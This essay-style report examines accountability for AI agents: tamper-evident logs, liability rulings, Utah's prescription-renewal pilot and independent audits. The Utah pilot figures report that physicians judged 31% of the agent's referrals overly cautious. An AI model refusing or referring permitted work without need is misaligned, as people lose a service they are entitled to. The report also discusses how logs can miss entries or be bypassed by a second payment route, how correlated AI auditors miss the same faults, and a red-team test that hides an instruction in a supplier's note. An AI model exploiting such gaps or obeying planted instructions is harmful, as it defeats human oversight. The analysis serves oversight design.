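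The 8.3 milliseconds that Aegis added is the delay for one call at a time. Shaw tested a control called Oathpost under load. Oathpost saves each decision to a hash chain before it lets the agent proceed. Saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Each entry needs the hash of the one before, so the software has to write them one after another. A single customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

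At ten decisions per refund, that is about 21,000 refunds an hour, plenty for an ordinary day. In the slowest of Shaw's five repetitions, the limit was 19.4 decisions a second, or about 7,000 refunds an hour, and refund requests might exceed that after a storm grounds hundreds of flights. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a server could well be faster. Four customers with separate chains reached about 3.1 times the throughput of one, which suggests that a large airline could also split its log to handle more refunds.

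### Records that are intact but incomplete

A more serious objection is that a log can pass every check and still lack entries. If the last 20 entries of a hash chain disappear, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so replaying it would not reveal the loss. Ojewale and colleagues, however, expect an auditor who replays the chain to notice if someone has cut it short.

A log can lose an entry without anyone tampering with it. Some databases can report an entry as saved a fraction of a second before writing it to disk. In Shaw's example, an agent receives permission for a $450 refund and pays it just before the database crashes. When the database restarts, the entry is gone, but the chain still verifies.

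Shaw tested whether Oathpost prevents this. Oathpost returns an error instead of an answer if it cannot save a decision. Shaw did 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a network failure or a full disk, and compared the log with a separate list of the answers that the requesting software had received. Across 155,946 requests, no decision was missing from the log or appeared in it twice. Shaw then set the database to confirm entries early and crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions were lost, but all five chains still passed verification.

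The airline would get this protection only by choosing the stricter setting, which blocks the refund until logging works again. By default, Oathpost's client software lets a call go ahead when it gets no answer, and leaves a marker to show the gap. Under the stricter setting, passengers would have to wait whenever the log failed, which seems reasonable for payments but perhaps not for questions about baggage.

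Shaw also found 287 logged decisions that never reached the requesting software and 4,548 that arrived after it would normally have stopped waiting. A logged decision to allow a refund therefore doesn't prove that the agent paid it.

Shaw's tests assume that the operator is honest and that every call goes through Oathpost. If a developer gives the agent a second route to the payment system, refunds made by that route leave no entry, so checking the log cannot reveal them. The airline needs a list that somebody else keeps, such as the card processor's monthly statement. If a refund is on the statement but not in the log, either the agent's software failed to record it or somebody made it without using that software.

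## The view that a named person or firm must answer for the agent

Suppose the log shows that the airline's agent paid the $240 to a thief. The passenger still doesn't have her money, and somebody has to pay her.

An agent can't answer for its own mistakes. It owns nothing, so a court can't make it pay damages, and a renewal agent has no medical licence for a board to take away. The airline can pay the passenger, and it can rewrite the agent's instructions, restrict the payment tool or switch the agent off. If it has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has a reason to take these steps before another passenger loses money. On this view, someone with that authority over the agent must answer for whatever it does. The passenger doesn't need to find out how the agent works or which supplier caused the mistake. She claims from the airline, which can try to recover the money from its suppliers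 under its contracts with them.

### Two court cases

Air Canada tried to avoid this responsibility when a customer, Jake Moffatt, brought a claim against it. The airline suggested that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

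In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked, since Moffatt had kept a screenshot of its answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot could only give information, not issue refunds.

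*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier of software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without success and that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Together the rulings make it possible for a supplier to be liable to people with whom it has no contract, though neither decided whether the software discriminates.

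Lawsuits are a weak incentive when each loss is small. If the airline's agent wrongly refuses 500 refunds of $240, the airline keeps $120,000 it owes. If only 2% of those passengers pursue a claim, it pays back $2,400. A regulator can look at all 500 refusals together, which is one reason it matters whom regulators consider responsible. In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or use, which matches the Canadian tribunal's position on chatbots.

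### Utah's prescription agent

Utah has had to work out responsibility in much more detail, because a mistake in renewing a prescription could injure someone. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, launch an agent that renews prescriptions. State and federal law technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

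The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

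A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient verifies her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The agent matches the name and the drug, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
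4. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the agent approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The agreement reduces the amount of human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
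|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase 2. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance, and the office must approve the change. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the signed agreement requires it to check all of them.

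Every month, Doctronic must report to the office how many requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report also includes a random sample of cases with the patients' details removed. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

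### Who pays if a renewal harms a patient

The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so a patient can sue Doctronic if a renewal harms her. It also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the agent and requires it to cover any claims against the state office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot.

Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agent's service was part of the same website, so a patient who accepted the terms might have given up much of what the agreement preserved. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article by the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello, listed this in March among the pilot's unresolved problems.

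The state agreed two months later. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages cap for renewals. The office now says it bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them either to carry insurance for AI claims or to show that they can pay such claims themselves.

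The physicians' accountability is less clear. Every renewal goes out under the name and licence of a physician at the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct if she only lent her name to the agent's renewals and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider, though a patient could still sue her.

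The clause on remedies also differs between pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla Health's agent for diagnosing and treating acne, refers to people who are "physically harmed", whereas Doctronic's agreement covers anyone harmed. A patient who lost money or privacy could probably still sue Nolla under other laws, since the agreement keeps in force all laws it doesn't expressly waive, but Nolla could cite the narrower clause in its defence.

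### The first results

In May 2026 the state published figures from the pilot's first five months, all from phase 1. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

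For every 100 requests, this gives:

- about 66 renewals that the agent recommended and the physician accepted;
- about 6 that the agent recommended and the physician questioned;
- about 19 referrals that the physician considered appropriate;
- about 9 referrals that the physician considered unnecessary.

The figures suggest that the agent can tell easy cases from harder ones. If a physician who called a referral unnecessary would have renewed the prescription, physicians would have renewed about 74 of the 100. An agent that approved every request would therefore have had an agreement rate of about 74%, well below 91%.

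They provide much less evidence of how often the agent makes a dangerous mistake. Suppose the physicians reviewed 250 requests, the agent recommended 180 of them for renewal, and the physicians agreed with 164 of those recommendations. The agreement rate would be 91%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. Even if none of the 180 renewals was dangerous, the state could be only 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous renewals was below 3/180, or about 1 in 60. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 167 dangerous ones.

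A larger sample would narrow these ranges but would not correct for missing information, because the physicians judged each renewal on what the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped one of her drugs, the agent and the physician could agree and both be wrong. In its May memorandum, the state acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not her laboratory results or the notes from a hospital stay. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records or have a free video appointment. It did not recommend making either mandatory, because the estimated 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider might lose access to the service.

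The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which needs good figures to move to the next phase. Outsiders can't tell from an agreement rate whether the reviewers approved bad renewals, because a physician who approves nearly everything without reading it closely would also produce a high rate.

The state also published a higher figure: at least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of the agent's recommendations. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. To measure agreement fairly, Doctronic would also have to send a random sample of accepted renewals to a second physician.

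The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, offers a better test, which is whether reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. If two competent physicians disagree on 9% of renewals, nobody should expect them to agree with the agent on more than 91%. But two physicians who see the same incomplete file can make the same mistake.

None of these figures measures what happened to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the agent, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits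 because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the agent was in use. On 20 April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, since someone has to check whether the dose is still right and whether the patient has developed side effects or started another drug. Patients who keep renewing without this check can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

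The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that practising specialists had vetted the plan before launch, that the agent had to ask about the things the board listed, and that a physician still approved every renewal. The state promised to involve the board more, and the state and the board have since set up a working group. In a footnote, the state added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

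This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because in phase 1 a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It did not address phases 2 and 3, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy before a physician sees them, if one sees them at all.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents doctors of internal medicine, focused on those later phases in a letter to the board on 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the agent is safe to work independently, and that physicians should stay involved because they had questioned some renewals. It also warned of unresolved questions about liability and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. The college wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the state let the agent renew prescriptions without prior review.

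The state had already given its main argument for the pilot in its memorandum. Doctors often approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. Patients are also harmed when they don't take their medicines, and the state cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The comparison with current practice is fair, and the college says little about it in its letter. But the deaths have many causes, including cost, and the pilot has not yet shown how many patients take their medicines more regularly because of the agent. The state also concedes in the memorandum that pharmacists often know their customers, and that missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the agent deals with.

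The state has moved towards its critics on independent evidence. In March it had no plans for an outside evaluation, according to the summary of Mello's article. About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that the office had begun an independent review. Outsiders will also validate the company's data, according to the slides for the medical board. No results from the review appear to be public yet.

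The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a decision by the office. The pilot seems to have continued, since Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described it as running on 1 December. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

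### The problem of many hands

Suppose that in phase 3 the agent renews a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. Doctronic designed the questions, and another company may have trained the model. The Surescripts record was out of date, and the patient didn't mention her symptoms. The pharmacist dispensed the drug, a physician's name was on the prescription, and the state had approved the drug for the pilot. Each party could truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

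When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone whose own part was bad enough to deserve the blame. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She added that people tend to blame the computer, and that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for them. Doctronic's original terms of service are a good example of the second practice.

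Nissenbaum recommended strict liability, under which the producer pays for the harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. This separates two questions that the problem of many hands combines: who should compensate the patient, and who was at fault. The patient is compensated without having to show who was at fault. A log that shows which component took which step would then help the firms settle that question among themselves.

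Under strict liability, a company that has to pay for every injury, including those a careful doctor would also have caused, may charge more or withdraw a service that helps most of its users. Strict liability also works only if the company can pay, which is why Utah's insurance requirement matters as much as the right to sue.

### Blame for the nearest human

Naming a person can also put the blame on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company that built it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot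 disconnected, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that attributing the crash to pilot error hid how much automation had shaped the situation the pilots faced.

One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

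That case also supports the reply to Elish that the nearest human is sometimes at fault, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. A rule that always moved the blame to the company would give operators less reason to pay attention. The blame also doesn't always fall on an employee. In Moffatt's case, the airline tried to blame the software and had to pay anyway.

Experiments with mock jurors give Elish some support. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Without AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but was only 48.8% when jurors were also told that half of the system's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after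 seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The participants read short summaries and heard no lawyers, so real juries may decide differently. But the results suggest that using AI can increase a doctor's legal risk, and that the risk depends on working arrangements that the hospital may have chosen.

In Utah, the physician whose name is on the renewals could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. The promise not to discipline her reduces that danger, but it also weakens the state's claim that a practitioner is accountable for every order. A physician who never sees a renewal can't fairly be held accountable for it, so either she needs a real chance to stop it or someone else must be accountable.

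On 24 November 2026 the state published draft legislation that takes this approach. A clinician's review would count as meaningful only if she evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, and could change or reject it. Review would not count if she checked only a sample, checked outputs afterwards, or had more cases than she had time to judge. By this definition, Doctronic's agent would have no meaningful review in phases 2 and 3.

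If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. That means the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, which largely solves the problem of many hands for the patient. No pilot agreement could waive malpractice liability.

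The law would presume that a clinician who relied on a wrong output had met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could challenge this presumption. The hospital and the developer would get no such presumption. Hospitals would also have to state in writing, for every AI tool, who may overrule it and who answers legal claims.

The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital configuring such a system might itself count as a controller. The hospital could then have to pay all of a patient's damages for a fault in the developer's model, and would depend on its contract with the developer to get the money back.

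## The view that outsiders must audit the agent

The airline chooses which refunds to test its agent on and which results to publish. The agent itself generates the reasons for a refusal, and the airline or its suppliers control the software that produces the log. These companies all gain if the agent looks good, so a passenger who distrusts them has little reason to trust their evidence. The same problem arises in Utah, where the physicians who judge Doctronic's renewals work for Doctronic.

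A company's own tests can understate its agent's failure rate even when its staff are honest. The airline's staff might test the agent only on the kinds of ticket they thought of and find a failure rate of 0.5%. An outside auditor might add tickets that a passenger had already changed twice, or requests in broken English, and find 4%. An outsider who audits several companies on the same platform can also recognise a common fault that each company would mistake for an isolated complaint.

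On this view, tests, reasons and logs are all useful, but someone without a stake in the result should choose the tests, check the reasons and verify the logs. Investors already expect this of company accounts, which the directors prepare and an outside accountant examines.

### Three kinds of independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too crude for agents. An accounting firm with no ties to the airline might examine the refund agent's traces with a language model from the same family and overlook the same mistakes. It might also rely on logs that the airline can edit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give each audit three grades:

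| Grade | Auditor (P) | Shared technology (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records, with hashes that an outside witness holds |
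| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that certifies which code produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

The score follows this weakest-link rule because a company seeking an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get a 0 if the auditor used the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work.

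The evidence grades are stricter than the four levels of log integrity that Nian and colleagues proposed. A log that the airline signs with its own key could reach the top level of their scale, but its evidence grade is only 1 unless an outsider also holds the hashes.

Official guidance is usually less specific. In September 2026 the UK government published a risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. A team could follow this advice with testers who use the agent's own model.

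### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one missed. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that two reviewers each miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose the refund agent fails to notice 20% of false claims, and so does the AI system that audits it. If their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both miss 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, the result is

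0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

Out of 1,000 false claims, the agent misses 200. An unrelated system would have caught 160 of those, leaving 40 undetected, but the auditing system catches only 80, leaving 120.

More auditors of the same kind add surprisingly little. The effective number of independent auditors among *n* is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, three auditors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 1.8, and no number is equivalent to more than two. This concern is realistic, since one measured panel of nine AI judges provided only about two independent votes.

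The effective number describes how much an average of the auditors' verdicts varies, so it doesn't determine how many faults all of them will miss. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, gave an example in which every auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is about 0.44. Nine auditors could all miss as many as 4.6% of faults if there are some that every auditor with the same technology misses, but the figure could be 0.9% if faults merely vary in difficulty. An airline would need to test panels of at least three auditors to learn which case was closer to the truth.

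Auditors can also make the same mistakes as the agent without sharing any technology with it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the audit therefore reduces the correlation between its errors and the agent's but won't remove it. A person who redoes the check by hand may struggle with the same hard cases.

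### Auditing a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is an agent that checks a company's purchases. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivered goods, flags mismatches and drafts findings. An audit of it would have seven steps:

1. **Inventory.** List the agent's tools, passwords, memory and connected systems, and do the same for any AI agent that helps with the audit.
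2. **Control.** Establish who runs, pays for, hosts and can instruct each side. This determines P.
3. **Technology.** Compare the models, tools, safeguards and hosting on both sides, as they were actually running. This determines S, which can't exceed 1 if a supplier withholds the details.
4. **Evidence.** For every record the audit relies on, establish who could have altered it and what it covers. E is the grade of the weakest essential record.
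5. **Testing.** Try to make the agent fail, using different technology from the agent's. A tester might hide an instruction in a supplier's note telling the agent to ignore a mismatch.
6. **Opinion.** A named person, never an AI system, signs the opinion and has the authority to withhold it.
7. **Report.** Publish the opinion with all three grades. If anyone has measured the auditor's own performance, include both the faults it misses and its false alarms.

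Auditors record coverage in step 4 because a genuine record can be incomplete. A company that tried the grades on its own archive of web pages found 74 addresses where its software had apparently stopped reading at its size limit. Each page's hash was correct but covered only the beginning of the page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how likely different audits are to find and report a fault that the agent has missed. In the table, "separate technology" means S = 3, and "certified records" means E = 3.

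| Audit | P, S, E | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice with a new payee | Log altered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, separate technology, certified records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% |
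| Outside firm, separate technology, certified records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, certified records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from assumed values, not from real audits. For the 5.9%, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the procurement agent. Under that assumption, the auditing agent catches only 9.9% of the faults the procurement agent missed. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the figure to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Under other assumptions they consider plausible, it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% is also uncertain, and falls to 45.8% if the top technology grade is no better at catching hidden instructions than a model from another vendor.

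In the calculation, an internal team with separate technology does much better than an outside firm that uses the agent's model family. This counts against the simple version of the view, that hiring an outsider is enough. For hidden instructions, the ranking would reverse only if the internal team reported fewer than about one in ten of the faults it found. But the calculation leaves out what human auditors notice themselves. An outside accountant who compares a sample of invoices by hand doesn't depend on any model, so the outside firm could do much better than the calculated 8.9%.

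The overall grade can also mislead. The internal team with separate technology gets a 1 but has a 51.6% chance of catching a hidden instruction, compared with 45.8% for an audit graded 2 on all three scales. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They suggest minimum grades that depend on an agent's risk, such as 2 on each scale for high-risk uses, but call them placeholders until someone plants faults in working agents and measures how many the auditors find. They also warn that people with an interest in the market for audits may propose frameworks like theirs.

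### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits since July 2023. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates in the city.

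The law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It would cover an agent that ranked applicants if the employer used the rankings in one of these ways. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still hire and pay the auditor, so the auditor would normally get a 2 for P. The definition doesn't cover shared technology or the quality of the evidence.

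For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The ratio for women is 0.470/0.480, or about 0.98. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

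One decision can change the ratio for a small group a lot. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but then nobody checks how the tool treats those applicants.

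If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. That share may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio between the two groups is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

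Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits had little connection with real hiring, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also share an audit that combines data from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

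Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and a_sel of the a_app known applicants from group *a* were successful, the group's true selection rate SR_a lies in the range

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR_a ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The city's example has 250 such applicants. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, depending on how many of them were selected. The impact ratio would then be between 0.51 and 1.27, rather than 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the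 same mix of backgrounds as the others.

The audits also only had to cover race and sex. An audit limited to those categories could not have tested the claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that screening software discriminated by age.

### Missing reports and weak enforcement

Most employers have published neither an audit report nor a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

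This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool because a manager gives more weight to something else. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two companies could use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider can't see how much weight either gives to the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others should have.

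The published results probably also look better than the unpublished ones. In the 2023 reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city took down a report with low ratios before the study began.

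An employer can have a good financial reason to do this. The fine for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

The city did little to find missing or faulty reports. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called its helpline to complain, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

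New York's experience is stronger evidence against this law than against outside audits. The city let employers decide whether the law applied, collected no reports centrally and waited for complaints from applicants who rarely knew that a tool had screened them. But New York's experience also shows that requiring employers to hire an outside auditor achieves little unless someone checks the auditor's work.

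In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the lawyers Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's new law, by contrast, requires employers to tell applicants about such AI tools but doesn't require bias audits. The law takes effect in October 2027. Courts may still consider an employer's voluntary tests when deciding a discrimination claim.

### Certificates for companies and agents

Companies can also ask an outside body to certify how they manage AI. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. To be certified, a company must show that it has a policy on AI, assesses the risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects the problems it finds. Like a SOC 2 report, the certificate covers the company's processes, not the decisions of any one agent.

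A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it regulates these bodies' impartiality but does not address whether their tools share technology with the system under review, or who could have altered the evidence. They suggest that certifiers start publishing the three grades voluntarily.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents, in 2025. It combines a review of the vendor's controls with technical tests of the agent, so it comes closer to what the airline's passengers need. But a vendor that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

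The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, but for most of the uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give such a self-assessment a 1 for P, and an assessment by an official outside body a 3.

### Model validation in banks

Banks have long had a different arrangement, in which specialists inside the bank challenge the work of the people who build its models. Federal supervisors have given banks guidance on this since 2011, and they replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough influence in the bank to get the model changed.

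For a credit-scoring model, these experts would first examine the design, the data and the assumptions. They would then compare predicted defaults with actual ones and keep monitoring the model for declines in performance. The comparison is poor at detecting wrongful refusals, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If the bank bought the model, the vendor may withhold the code and data, but the bank should still validate it or hire someone to do so.

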